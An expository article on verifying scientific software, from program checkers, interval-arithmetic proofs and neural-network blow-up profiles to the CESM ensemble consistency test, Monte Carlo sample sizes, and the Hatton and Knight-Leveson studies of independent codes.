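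Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, put such tests into a general framework. Their checker examines the program's output on one input and may also run the program on other inputs. If the program is correct on every input, the checker must almost always accept. If the output on this input is wrong, it must almost always reject. If the program is correct on this input but wrong on others, the checker may accept or reject. They also wanted the checker to take less time than the program, not counting the extra runs, so that it could not redo the calculation and repeat the same mistake.

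One of their examples is a program that decides whether two networks are the same apart from the labels on their points. If the program answers yes, the checker can use it to find which points correspond, and then compare the connections directly. A no is harder to check because there is no matching to inspect. The checker tosses a coin to choose one of the networks, shuffles its labels, and runs the program on the shuffled copy and the first network. If the networks differ, a correct program always answers yes when the copy came from the first network and no when it came from the second. If they are the same, shuffled copies of one look just like shuffled copies of the other, so the program's answer can match the coin toss only half the time.

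A project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, describes program checking as a compromise between proving a program correct, which is hard, and testing it, which gives no mathematical guarantee. However, the check has to accompany every run whose answer matters.

### From a residual to a proof

The rule of one eighth also holds for the rod's differential equation itself, −u″ = f. If a smooth function v is zero at both ends, it differs from the true temperature by at most an eighth of the largest residual, f + v″ in absolute value, anywhere along the rod. This bound also covers discretisation error, because it holds regardless of how v was computed.

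Suppose somebody guesses a solution for the heat supply π² sin πx. With s short for x(1 − x), the guess is v = (π²/3)(s + s²). Its second derivative gives −v″ = 4π²x(1 − x), so the residual is

π² [sin πx − 4x(1 − x)]

This is zero at both ends and in the middle. A tester who looked only at those three points would think the guess was perfect. Between them, the residual reaches 0.553 in size, near x = 0.15 and x = 0.85, so the guess is off by at most 0.069. (It is actually off by at most 0.028.)

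To turn this into a proof, the tester needs a limit on the residual at every point of the rod. Sampling more points can't provide this, so the tester uses interval arithmetic. The computer replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit and calculates with both, rounding lower limits down and upper limits up so that the true result always lies between them. For x between 0.1 and 0.2, the sine is between 0.309 and 0.588, and 4x(1 − x) is between 4 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.32 and 4 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.72. The bracket in the residual is therefore between −0.411 and 0.268.

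That range is correct but far too wide, because the calculation treats x and 1 − x as if they could vary separately. Using shorter pieces of the rod narrows the range. For x between 0.15 and 0.151, the same steps give a range from −0.060 to −0.052, and the true value is about −0.056. Repeating the calculation on 1,000 such pieces, which cover the whole rod, proves a useful bound. *Non-uniqueness for the Complex Ginzburg-Landau Equation* (2026) uses the term "rigorous numerics" for computations like this, which account for every source of error, including rounding and discretisation.

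The rod equation is linear and certainly has a solution. With a nonlinear equation, a small residual does not even show that a solution exists. For x² + 0.0001 = 0, the guess x = 0 leaves a residual of 0.0001, but no real number satisfies the equation.

The Newton-Kantorovich theorem gives a condition that rules this out. For an equation F(x) = 0 and an approximate solution x̂, let η be the length of the first Newton step, |F(x̂)/F′(x̂)|. Let K be a limit on how fast the slope F′ changes near x̂, divided by the size of the slope at x̂. If Kη is at most 1/2, Newton's method starting from x̂ converges to a true solution, whose distance from x̂ is at most

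(1 − √(1 − 2Kη)) / K

For x² − 2 = 0 and the guess 1.4, η is 0.0143 and K is 0.714. Their product is 0.0102, so the theorem guarantees a root within 0.0144 of 1.4. The actual distance is 0.0142. For x² + 0.0001 = 0 and the guess 0.01, the residual is smaller, but the equation has no real root, and the condition correctly fails because Kη is 1.

When the unknown is a function, F′ becomes the linearised equation, which describes how a small change in the function changes the residual. A bound on its inverse takes the place of ‖A⁻¹‖. *On the non-uniqueness of solutions of the axi-symmetric swirl-free Navier-Stokes equations, II* (2026) describes a common approach to computer-assisted proofs about such equations, which combines rigorous bounds on the linearisation with a fixed-point argument. The fixed-point argument shows that a correction procedure keeps the approximation within a small neighbourhood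 and leads to a function that needs no further correction.

These bounds can take far more work than the approximate solution. *Finite-time blow-up for the real-valued defocusing energy-supercritical NLW* (2026), a proof about a wave equation, reduces its problem to a finite list of inequalities that a computer checks in interval arithmetic. The proof covers only three combinations of spatial dimension and exponent, chosen to keep that finite part manageable.

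### Solutions found by a neural network

One of the main uses of such proofs is to settle whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. A singularity, or blow-up, occurs if a flow that starts out smooth develops an infinitely steep change in velocity within a finite time. An ordinary simulation cannot follow the flow all the way to that moment. Mathematicians therefore look for a flow that keeps the same shape while shrinking and speeding up, and they rescale space and time so that the shape stands still. If the blow-up happens at time 1, the rescaled position is

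y = x / (1 − t)^(1+λ)

The unknowns are now the profile, which is a smooth, fixed shape, and the number λ, which sets how fast that shape shrinks. Smooth profiles seem to exist only for isolated values of λ.

Wang, Bennani and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery of Unstable Singularities*, searched for profiles that are very hard to reach by simulating the flow over time, because the slightest disturbance would prevent them from forming. They represented each profile by a small neural network, a flexible formula with a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of adjustable numbers. They trained the network by adjusting these numbers to reduce the residual in the rescaled equations. For some profiles, they then trained a second network to correct the first one's remaining error.

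They studied the Córdoba-Córdoba-Fontelos (CCF) equations, a simplified one-dimensional model; the equations for flow through a porous material such as soil; and the Boussinesq equations, which also describe atmospheric flows. When the flow has a boundary, the Boussinesq equations closely match the Euler equations for flow that is symmetric about an axis.

| Equations | Profiles | Largest residual, roughly |
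|---|---|---|
| CCF | Stable and first unstable | 10⁻¹³ |
| CCF | Second unstable | 10⁻⁷ |
| Porous material | Stable and three unstable | 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| Boussinesq | Stable and three unstable | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |

An earlier network for the Boussinesq equations had errors of about 10⁻³. Training a network to minimize the residual can make it small only at the points used in training, so Wang and colleagues measured the largest residual on a dense grid of validation points. They also fixed the scale of each profile, because the numbers would not be comparable otherwise.

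Two further checks did not rely on the size of the residual. They counted each profile's unstable directions, meaning independent ways in which a disturbance could grow, and found the number they expected from theory, with one for the first unstable profile, two for the second and so on. They also changed λ slightly to see how many of its digits the solution determined. They could not reliably judge the accuracy of λ for a fourth unstable candidate for the Boussinesq equations, so they list it as unvalidated.

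None of this proves that the exact profiles exist. Even with a residual of 10⁻¹³ at a finite set of points, a proof would also need a bound on the residual between those points and a bound on the inverse of the linearised equation. Wang and colleagues said that a rigorous proof for the first unstable CCF profile was in preparation, but they reported no proofs for the new unstable profiles in the other two sets of equations.

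Jiajie Chen and Thomas Hou had proved blow-up from the stable Boussinesq profile, and the matching result for the Euler equations in a cylinder. *Singularity Formation* (2026) explains that they obtained the approximate profile they started from by solving the rescaled equations forward in time, without a neural network. They also had to prove that a flow starting near the profile stays near it until the blow-up. *Nonuniqueness of Leray-Hopf solutions to the unforced incompressible 3D Navier-Stokes Equation* (2025), which appeared in the same month as the work by Wang and colleagues, states that no computer-assisted proof yet justified the profiles that neural networks had found for the Boussinesq equations.

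Later work has improved the numerical evidence faster than it has produced proofs. *Resolving Sharp Gradients of Unstable Singularities to Machine Precision via Neural Networks* (2025) reached residuals of about 10⁻¹³ on further profiles and numerically confirmed a fourth unstable profile for porous material. *Self-Similar Singularity of the Euler Equations on ℝ³* (2026) presents a profile computed by a neural network for the harder case with no boundary and converts it into piecewise polynomials, which are easier to bound with interval arithmetic. Its companion, *Stability Framework for the Singularity of the Euler Equations on ℝ³* (2026), reduces that profile's stability to a finite list of numerical conditions, which still needed rigorous verification.

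In November 2026, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a co-author of the 2025 work, claimed a proof of blow-up for the Navier-Stokes equations, which include friction. Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the strategy as building an approximate solution numerically and then using rigorous perturbation theory to obtain an exact one. The proof comes with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. But according to Faisal's *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (2026), the Lean version assumes that a suitable numerical profile exists, and on 21 November neither the profile nor a separate interval-arithmetic check of it was public. Until others can run that check, they can confirm at most the reasoning and must trust the numbers.

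### Answers with no cheap check

To check an answer by substitution, a tester needs an equation that the answer must satisfy and enough of the answer to substitute into it. A tester who has only the drag on an aircraft, which is a single number, cannot substitute it into the equations of air flow. The tester also needs the velocity and pressure at every grid point, which large simulations often do not save.

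Even with complete output, the check may take as much computation as the original calculation. The forward Euler method computes each new position and velocity from a simple formula, so checking a step by substitution requires evaluating that formula again. Later steps can also magnify a small residual, so checking every step does not by itself bound the final error.

Averages over random runs are harder still to check. If a program simulates a million particles and outputs that 3.1% pass through a shield, the tester has no simple equation to substitute that figure into. Unless the average can be derived from theory, the tester has to run another simulation. The same is true of a traffic model that consists only of rules for individual drivers, because the length of the resulting jam is defined only by running the rules.

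The hard part of checking an answer to an optimisation problem is showing that no better one exists. Sometimes a short proof is enough. Suppose a factory wants to make 3x + 2y as large as possible, subject to x + y ≤ 4 and x ≤ 2, and a program proposes x = 2 and y = 2, for a total of 10. Adding twice the first limit to the second gives 3x + 2y ≤ 10, so no plan can exceed 10. Every linear problem of this kind with a best answer has such a proof, and a good solver can print it along with the answer. If a program instead looks for the shortest round trip through several hundred cities, a tester can easily add up the length of the proposed route, but nobody knows a method that always gives a short proof that no other route is shorter.

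## Telling a fault from rounding, chance and chaos

A heat balance or a residual rarely matches theory exactly, even when the code is correct. The tester has to choose a tolerance, the largest discrepancy to accept, and this can matter as much as the choice of check. The tolerance must be larger than the discrepancies that a correct program produces and smaller than those that faults produce.

### The last digits

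Most scientific programs store numbers to about 16 significant digits and round after every operation, so the order of the operations affects the result. On an ordinary computer, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, but adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. When a program splits a long sum between processors, the order of the additions depends on the number of processors. A new compiler may rearrange the arithmetic or use fused multiply-add, an instruction that multiplies and adds with one rounding instead of two. In all these cases, a test that requires identical output can fail even though nobody has made a mistake.

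Suppose a tester stores the output of the correct rod code and compares every later version with it. Reordering the arithmetic changes the temperatures by perhaps one part in 10¹⁴, while mistyping the conductivity as 1.01 changes them by one part in 100. Almost any tolerance between those two values will separate the fault from rounding. The range of usable tolerances is narrower for a sensitive problem, because a condition number of 40,000 can make four or five of the 16 digits unreliable.

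Comparing the output with the exact solution leaves an even narrower range of usable tolerances, because the tolerance must also allow for discretisation error. For the sine problem with 16 intervals, the correct code is off by 0.32% at the midpoint and the faulty code by 0.67%. With a tolerance of 0.5%, only the correct code passes, but at 1% both pass and at 0.1% both fail. With 8 intervals, the faulty code happens to be more accurate, so no tolerance can pass the correct code and fail the faulty one.

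If the tolerance is too loose, a test misses faults that only degrade the results. Kanewala and Bieman mention off-by-one errors of this kind that reduced the precision of some seismic data programs. If the tolerance is too tight, developers waste time on false alarms, and Price-Broncucia, Baker and colleagues (2025) warn in *The ensemble consistency test* that too many false alarms could put developers off using a test at all.

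Rounding can make a program's output appear to refute a theorem. In an example from Weyuker, a program estimates π, and in theory successive estimates bracket the true value. Because of rounding, the computed brackets cannot all contain π.

Archimedes' method shows how this can happen. For a circle of radius 1, half the perimeter of a polygon drawn inside it is less than π, and half the perimeter of one drawn around it is more. If q is the square of the inner polygon's side, doubling the number of sides changes it to

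2 − √(4 − q)

A hexagon has q = 1. Suppose the computer keeps only four decimals of each square root in this formula. After three doublings, the 48-sided polygons give a range for π of 3.138 to 3.145. After a fourth, the 96-sided polygons give a range of 3.148 to 3.149. The ranges do not overlap, even though the program contains no coding mistake. The last doubling calculates 2 − 1.9957 = 0.0043, which leaves only two significant digits of q.

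### Measuring the effect of rounding

The most direct way to check whether rounding is the cause is to repeat the calculation with more digits. With eight decimals, the two brackets become 3.139 to 3.146 and 3.141 to 3.143, and the contradiction disappears. If it had remained, the tester would have had good reason to suspect a fault. But higher precision can make a large program very slow, and it does not correct a constant typed with too few digits.

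Reordering the operations takes less work. The tester can run the program on different numbers of processors, with different compiler settings, or with its sums added in reverse order, and see how much the results vary. The range is only a rough guide to the rounding error, because a few reorderings may all happen to give similar errors.

A more systematic method is to round each result up or down at random. The CADNA library does this three times for every operation and estimates how many digits are reliable from how closely the three results agree. The Verificarlo compiler inserts randomised arithmetic without changes to the source code, so a tester can run the program many times and look at the spread of results. If the square roots in the π calculation are rounded this way, the lower estimate from 96 sides comes out as 3.111, 3.148 or 3.184, so the bracket from 3.148 to 3.149 is far less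 precise than it appears.

Random rounding measures how stable the digits are, not whether they are right. The rod code with the mistyped conductivity gives a wrong midpoint temperature of 0.990 under uniform heating, yet nearly all of its 16 digits are stable. The method can also interfere with a correct program, because some algorithms calculate the rounding error of each addition and put it back later, which relies on predictable rounding.

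### When a last digit changes everything

In a chaotic system, small differences grow until they are as large as the quantities themselves. One example is repeatedly replacing a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). Each step doubles a small difference on average, so two runs that start 10⁻¹⁴ apart are unrelated after about 50 steps. By then, no tolerance on the individual values can separate a fault from rounding. However, the values in a typical run average about 0.5 over thousands of steps, whatever the starting point, so a tester can compare averages instead.

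Climate models behave similarly. The Community Earth System Model (CESM), developed mainly at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, combines models of the atmosphere, ocean, land and ice in more than 2.5 million lines of code. Altuntas, Baker and colleagues write in *Specification and Verification for Climate Modeling* (2025) that chaos and the variety of computers often make it impossible to reproduce such a model's results digit for digit. Scientists must then work out whether a difference comes from a mistake or the model's natural variability.

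*A new ensemble-based consistency test for the Community Earth System Model* (Baker, Hammerling and colleagues, 2015) describes how people used to check the model by eye on a new computer. They simulated several hundred years, typically 400, compared the output with that from a trusted machine, and gave all the results to a senior climate scientist for approval. A test from 1997 that needed less computing set limits on how fast a tiny change in temperature could grow over the first few days. It became unusable when newer versions of the atmosphere model exceeded those limits within a few time steps, even without a fault.

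### The ensemble consistency test

Baker and colleagues replaced this judgment with a statistical test. It uses an ensemble, a set of runs of the same model from slightly different starting points, to measure how much correct runs differ from one another:

1. Run the accepted version 151 times on a trusted machine, for one simulated year each. The runs differ only in random changes of about 10⁻¹⁴ to the initial air temperatures.
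2. Average each of 120 output variables over the year and over the globe. Rescale each variable so that its mean across the ensemble is 0 and its standard deviation is 1.
3. Convert the variables to principal components, which are weighted combinations of variables that do not correlate with one another. Keep the first 50 and record the standard deviation of each across the ensemble.
4. Run the new version three times and calculate the same 50 components. A component fails in a run if it is more than two standard deviations from the ensemble mean.
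5. Reject the new version if at least three components each fail in at least two of the three runs.

The third step keeps the test from counting the same discrepancy several times, since many of the variables rise and fall together. It also lets the test detect unusual combinations. Price-Broncucia and colleagues give the example of heavy rain and a clear sky, which may each be normal but are suspicious together.

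Baker and colleagues tried different settings and chose these for a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. Price-Broncucia and colleagues show how to calculate the rate in the ideal case, where the components follow a normal distribution and their standard deviations are known exactly. The chance that a component falls more than two standard deviations from the mean in one run is r = 0.0455. The chance that it does so in at least two of three runs is

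p = 3r²(1 − r) + r³ ≈ 0.006

With 50 components, the chance that three or more fail in this way is about 0.35%. The real chance is higher because the test estimates the standard deviations from a limited number of runs.

The 2015 experiments gave these results:

| Change to the model | Versions that passed | Components that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler, optimisation or threading, expected to be harmless | 5 of 5 | 0 to 2 |
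| Physical or numerical parameters, expected to alter the climate | 1 of 11 | 9 to 45 in those rejected |
| Move to another machine or cluster | 6 of 9 | 4 or 5 in those rejected |
| More aggressive compiler optimisation | 2 of 3 | 38 in the one rejected |

The parameter change that passed the test increased or reduced the smoothing of small-scale motion. It probably affected extremes such as heavy rainfall, which barely change a yearly global average. The three rejected machines were close to the threshold, and when Baker and colleagues repeated the test on two of them, some attempts passed and others failed. The compiler result was much clearer, and the team decided not to use that compiler version because finding the exact cause in so much code would have taken too long.

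The method also caught mistakes that nobody had planted. An early form of the test failed on a single machine, Mira, because a fault in the cloud code made the atmosphere's energy balance wrong. The fault appeared only on machines that store the bytes of a number in the opposite order from most others. Later, the test failed on every supported machine after developers installed a new version of the sea-ice model that was not supposed to change the simulated climate. The failures led them to several errors and to parameters that needed retuning.

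### Shorter runs and larger ensembles

*Nine time steps* (Milroy, Baker and colleagues, 2018) introduced a version of the test that needs only nine time steps, or four and a half hours of simulated time, instead of a year. By then the tiny initial changes have spread to the other variables, but their effects are not yet large enough to hide a fault.

The ensemble test has been available in the CESM code since 2016. *Making root cause analysis feasible for large code bases* (2018) reports the test's use in moving the model from the Yellowstone supercomputer to its successor, Cheyenne. According to Price-Broncucia and colleagues, the test has recently caught errors introduced while rewriting parts of CESM for graphics processors. The developers do the ensemble runs, which take a lot of computing time, so someone testing a new installation needs to do only three short runs.

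The test's settings have had to change as the model has grown. The atmosphere part of CESM 2.3 has 275 usable output variables, up from 108 in version 1.3, and it takes 130 components to represent 95% of their variation. With the old limit of two standard deviations, the ideal false-alarm rate would be over 4%. Price-Broncucia and colleagues therefore recommend a limit of 2.24, along with seven time steps and an ensemble of 1,800 runs. The ensemble is large because a small one underestimates the spread of the lesser components, which makes normal runs look abnormal.

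They also adapted the test to another atmosphere model, MPAS-A, and tried it on a realistic mistake. Part of that model's code sets a minimum viscosity in the top three layers of the atmosphere, equal to a third, two thirds and all of a given value. They rewrote it to handle any number of layers, once correctly and once with an off-by-one error that made the fractions zero, a third and two thirds. After six simulated hours, the root-mean-square difference in horizontal wind from the original was too similar to tell the two versions apart, at 0.12430 for the correct one and 0.12436 for the faulty one.

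Each version was run 30 times, and the pass rule was applied to all 4,060 possible sets of three runs. The correct version failed in 0.22% of the sets and the faulty version in all of them. The pattern of differences across many variables can therefore be decisive evidence of a fault even when the size of a difference is not useful.

Smaller faults may still pass. The test always detected a 10% change in any of four MPAS-A parameters, and for one of them it detected a change of 0.1%. For the other three, the smallest detectable change was somewhere between 1% and 10%, so a constant that is wrong by 1%, like the conductivity in the rod code, could go unnoticed.

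A failed test does not always mean a fault. When MPAS-A was moved to a newer computer with its default settings, the test failed in 88% of the sets, but switching off fused multiply-add reduced this to 0.10%. Fused multiply-add rounds less often and should, if anything, be more accurate. The test shows only that two versions differ statistically, and a fault that was already in the accepted version will be in every run of the ensemble. The test is also of little use when developers add a new physical process, because they expect the results to change.

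*HECT* (2020) criticises the test for discarding information, which makes it more likely to miss changes that alter the climate, and proposes a test that works with high-dimensional output instead. Price-Broncucia and colleagues reply that global averaging has caused no problems in long use with the atmosphere model, and that it is hard to think of a realistic change that would leave all the averages unchanged. The change to the smoothing parameter in the 2015 experiments is a counterexample, although it was only one of many changes tested. Averaging did erase the effects of changes in an ocean model, which has far fewer output variables, so the reply holds for the atmosphere at best.

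### How many samples a random program needs

Monte Carlo programs use random numbers, for example to follow particles through a shield, and report an average over many samples. Even a correct program gives a slightly different average each time. If a single sample has standard deviation σ, the average of N independent samples has a standard deviation of σ/√N, called its standard error. Halving the standard error takes four times as many samples.

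Suppose the tester knows the correct average μ from theory and wants to detect a bias of 1%. A common rule is to report a fault when the result is more than three standard errors away, which happens by chance about once in 370 correct runs. A bias of 1% reaches that threshold when 0.01μ = 3σ/√N, so

N = (3σ / 0.01μ)²

If σ equals μ, this is 300², or 90,000 samples. A bias of 0.1% would need 9 million.

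Random walks can also solve the rod's grid equations. With 4 intervals and uniform heating of 8, a walker starts at the midpoint, moves left or right with equal probability, and stops at either end. Each step adds h²f/(2k), or 0.25 when k = 1, to a total. The average total over many walks approaches the midpoint temperature of 1, and the total for a single walk has a standard deviation of 0.71. Mistyping the conductivity as 1.01 changes the expected average to 0.9901. After 100 walks the standard error is 0.07, too large to reveal the fault. It takes about 46,000 walks for the difference to equal three standard errors.

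Detecting a bias in the rate of a rare event takes many more samples. If 3.1% of particles get through a shield, recording each particle as 1 or 0 gives a standard deviation 5.6 times the average. Detecting a 1% relative bias in that percentage then takes about 2.8 million particles.

These figures are minimums. The test catches a bias of exactly three standard errors only about half the time, because chance is as likely to move the result towards the correct value as away from it. To catch the bias about 98% of the time, the tester needs enough samples to make it five standard errors, which raises the 90,000 samples to 250,000. If the tester has no exact average and compares two versions of the program, each version needs twice as many samples because both results vary.

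If a project runs 100 independent tests every night, each with the limit of three standard errors, at least one will raise a false alarm about one night in four. Testers can repeat any failed test with new random numbers and a larger sample before anyone investigates. Alternatively, they can fix the seed, the number from which the program generates its random sequence, so that every run gives the same output. But then a harmless change in the order of the draws alters the results, just as reordering a sum does, and the tests cover only one of the many possible sequences.

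The formula for the standard error also assumes that the samples are independent. A program that simulates a liquid by moving one molecule at a time produces nearly identical successive states. If 100 of them carry only as much information as one independent sample, the true standard error is ten times what the formula gives. A tester who overlooks this will reject correct programs most of the time.

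## Comparing independent codes

The ensemble consistency test compares a climate model with an earlier version of itself, so it misses any fault that both versions contain. A program that somebody else wrote from scratch to the same specification is less likely to have the same fault. The tester can give both programs the same input and see whether the outputs match. In 1981 Martin Davis and Elaine Weyuker called such a second program a pseudo-oracle. Ideally it uses a different method from the first program. It can be slow and awkward to use, because only the tester runs it.

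The second program is called a pseudo-oracle because nobody knows that it is right either. If both programs solve the same problem and their outputs differ by more than the tolerance, at least one program is wrong, but the comparison does not show which. If the outputs match, the answer can still be wrong, but only through an error that both programs share.

### A second program for the rod

The temperature of the heated rod also follows from a formula that adds up the effect of the heat produced at each point s. For the midpoint it is

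u(½) = (1/k) ∫ G(s) f(s) ds

where the integral runs from 0 to 1, and G(s) is s/2 in the left half of the rod and (1 − s)/2 in the right half. A second programmer could write a program that evaluates this integral and never sets up the grid equations.

Suppose the heat supply is π² sin πx, so the midpoint temperature should be 1. The programmer uses the trapezoidal rule, which joins neighbouring values with straight lines and takes the area underneath. With 4 intervals, G times f is 0.872, 2.467 and 0.872 at the three inner points and zero at the ends. The program adds these values, multiplies the sum by the spacing of 0.25 and prints 1.0530, the same value that the correct grid code prints.

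Two programs that use different methods can agree to every digit on an answer that is 5% too high, although neither contains a mistake. This can happen when the two calculations are algebraically identical for the equation being solved, so they have the same discretisation error. Few people would notice this equivalence from reading the programs.

If the programmer instead uses Simpson's rule, which fits parabolas through the points, the outputs no longer match. The table compares this version with the correct grid code and with the one where the conductivity is mistyped as 1.01.

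| Intervals | Formula program | Correct grid code minus formula program | Faulty grid code minus formula program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.99281 | 0.0602 | 0.0498 |
| 8 | 0.99959 | 0.0134 | 0.0033 |
| 16 | 0.99998 | 0.0032 | −0.0067 |
| 32 | 1.00000 | 0.0008 | −0.0091 |

With 8 intervals, the faulty code looks better than the correct one, as it did in the test against the exact solution, and only further refinement reveals the fault.

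Suppose both programmers took the conductivity from the same printed table, and the table wrongly gives 1.01. The formula program also divides by 1.01, so both programs converge to 0.9901. The difference between them shrinks to zero at the expected rate, so refinement will not reveal the fault.

### Tracing a disagreement

When two programs disagree, the first things to check include whether both received the same input in the same units and whether both grids are fine enough. After that, the pattern of the disagreement can help locate the error. With 4 intervals and uniform heating, the faulty grid code's temperatures are 1% below the formula's at every point, which suggests a wrong multiplier. A shifted index or a mistake at one end of the rod would have changed the temperatures by different percentages at different points. Printing the coefficients of the grid equations shows 16.16 where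 there should be 16.

When the programs have many stages, the tester compares their intermediate results to find the first stage where they differ. Giving both programs the same intermediate result as input to the next stage keeps an early disagreement from hiding a later one. If it is still unclear which program is wrong, running both on a problem with a manufactured solution can show which one is.

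Finally, the tester corrects the suspected fault and runs the comparison again. Large programs contain many suspicious lines, so finding one proves little unless fixing it removes the disagreement.

### Nine seismic packages

Comparisons on this scale are rare because few organisations pay for the same program twice. Oil exploration was an exception. Companies process echoes from underground rock to decide where to drill, and competition led them to develop their own software in secret, often from the same published algorithms. Les Hatton and Andy Roberts compared these programs in a four-year study published in 1994. *The T-Experiments* (Hatton, 1997) describes the design.

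Hatton and Roberts compared nine packages that processed the same recordings from a marine survey. The packages were all written in Fortran, and each had around 750,000 lines, of which the study probably exercised about 150,000. The main sequence had 14 steps with published, unambiguous definitions, and a 46-page document fixed their order and every setting a user could choose. Hatton and Roberts compared the data after each step, using comparison software that they wrote in two independent versions.

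The first step only converted the recordings from one number format to another. Once two small faults in two of the packages had been found, the packages agreed after this step to within about 0.001%, the limit of their arithmetic. Their results then diverged, with an average difference of around 8% at the fourth comparison point and between 30% and 100% from the sixth to the tenth. A data compression step reduced the difference to about 20%, but it was back near 100% by the time the data reached the geologists. On data of this kind, a difference of 5% is visible to the eye.

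These figures exclude off-by-one errors, which made some results throughout the data one or two time samples too early or too late. Hatton and Roberts removed these shifts before calculating the differences, since they would have made the disagreement look worse.

Rounding does not explain the rest of the disagreement. In earlier work, a single seismic package run on different machines with different compilers gave results that agreed to four significant figures, while the nine packages agreed to only one. Some of the geological deductions required two or three significant figures, and geologists outside the study confirmed that the nine final images could lead to different conclusions about where the gas was. Hatton puts the cost of drilling a well in the wrong place at 20 million dollars.

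The package furthest from the others changed from step to step, so no single bad package was responsible. The differences also followed the structure of the underlying data, so a geologist could mistake them for real rock layers, which makes them more dangerous than random noise. Disagreement grew by about 1% for every 4,000 lines of code, according to the abstract of the 1994 paper, reprinted in It Will Never Work in Theory's *How Reliable is Scientific Software?* (2021).

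The best evidence that faults caused the discrepancies came from the developers. Hatton and Roberts went back to them several times, about different packages, and each time the developers found a fault whose correction made the discrepancy disappear. Hatton later wrote in *Defects, Scientific Computation and the Scientific Method* that some of these faults had stayed hidden for many years of running time, and that each correction brought the packages closer together. He acknowledged that nobody could say what they were converging to, because the rock could not be reached without drilling, which disturbs it.

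Hatton attributes all of the disagreement to software faults, which goes somewhat further than the traced cases support. Several discrepancies led to faults, but nobody traced all of them, so we do not know how much of the final 100% disagreement came from mistakes and how much from legitimate differences in how people coded the same mathematics. Even correct programs can disagree when the specification is inexact. The packages disagreed two to seven times as much on a further 20 steps, which used proprietary algorithms with less exact definitions.

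### Do independent programs fail independently?

Agreement between two programs is weaker evidence that their output is correct if they often make the same mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) measured how often separately written programs fail on the same inputs. The paper is about N-version programming, in which a safety-critical system runs several versions of a program at once and acts on the majority answer. The case for this method assumed that separately written versions fail independently. Some engineers also wanted to use it for testing, by running two versions on huge numbers of inputs and accepting the output whenever they agreed.

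In Knight and Leveson's experiment, students wrote 27 versions of the same program, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California at Irvine. The program read simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss their work with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, different for each student, before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 versions on a million random cases and compared 241 yes-or-no results per case with those of a "gold" program that had already been through several million tests.

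Six of the versions never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. If each version had failed independently at its observed rate, two or more should have failed together in about 127 of the million cases. They did so in 1,255, roughly ten times as many, and in two cases eight versions failed at once. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.5, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

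Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and version 20, from Irvine, failed in every one of those cases. If the two had failed independently, fewer than one shared failure would be expected. A tester using version 20 as a pseudo-oracle for version 8 would have had no fully correct output to compare with in any of the 323 cases. The comparison might still have caught some of the failures, because Knight and Leveson counted a version as failing if any of its 241 results was wrong, so two failing versions did not necessarily give the same output. But if both versions got the launch decision wrong, comparing their decisions could not have revealed the error, because the decision is either yes or no and their answers would have matched.

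Version 3 is a milder case. It failed 2,297 times, 325 of them together with version 20. The other 1,972 failures would have shown up as disagreements, and a tester needs only one to start looking for the fault. Shared failures therefore do less harm in testing than in a running system, which has to get every input right.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved more than one program. Two of the shared faults show how programmers can make the same mistake independently. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This works in exact arithmetic, but cosine changes very little near zero. An angle of 0.001 radians is twice as large as one of 0.0005, yet their cosines differ by only 0.0000004, so a comparison that ignores tiny differences can treat them as equal. The other fault concerned three points on a straight line. The angle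 at any one of them is either 0° or 180°, and more than one programmer forgot the 180° case.

The cosine mistake made more than one version fail on the same case only eight times, so versions that share a misunderstanding do not always fail together. With the straight-line mistake, one version failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on all 37 cases where the second did.

One objection is that students who have had similar teaching will make similar mistakes. Knight and Leveson reply that the students' backgrounds varied, that the shared faults they analysed all involved versions from both universities, and that the most experienced real-time programmer in the group had several faults in common with others. They also note that the programs had between 327 and 1,004 lines and solved a single problem, and that using several versions may still be useful, though it may be less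 reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson later published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, in which they accuse some critics of making inaccurate statements about the experiment.

Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded from the faults in these programs that minor differences in the development environment would do little to reduce correlated failures. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence for the most demanding systems. If two versions together are allowed only one failure in a billion hours, watching for that failure would take more than 100,000 years.

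Cost used to limit such experiments, since N versions cost about N times as much as one. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with many programs written to the same specification. Versions written by AI models may or may not make independent mistakes.

### How much agreement is worth

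A small calculation shows how a shared cause of error limits what a tester can learn from agreement. Suppose each code gives a wrong answer 10% of the time. In 2% of cases, a cause common to all the codes, such as a wrong table, makes them all give the same wrong answer. The remaining 8 percentage points of each code's error rate come from separate faults, which are independent and never lead two codes to the same wrong answer.

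The common cause is absent 98% of the time. Each code is right 90% of the time overall, so when the common cause is absent it is right with probability 0.90/0.98, or 0.918. Two codes agree on the right answer with probability 0.98 × 0.918², which is 0.827, and on a wrong one with probability 0.02. If they agree, the chance that the answer is wrong is therefore

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.827) = 2.4%

For more codes, the exponent 2 becomes the number of codes:

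| Codes | All agree and are right | All agree and are wrong | Some disagree | Chance of error if all agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.7% | 2.0% | 15.3% | 2.4% |
| 3 | 75.9% | 2.0% | 22.1% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 64.0% | 2.0% | 34.0% | 3.0% |

A second code is worthwhile because agreement cuts the chance of error from 10% to 2.4%. Further codes do not lower that chance, and the last column rises slightly. With more codes, it is more likely that at least one has a separate fault that prevents agreement on a correct result, while nothing prevents agreement on a wrong result due to the common cause.

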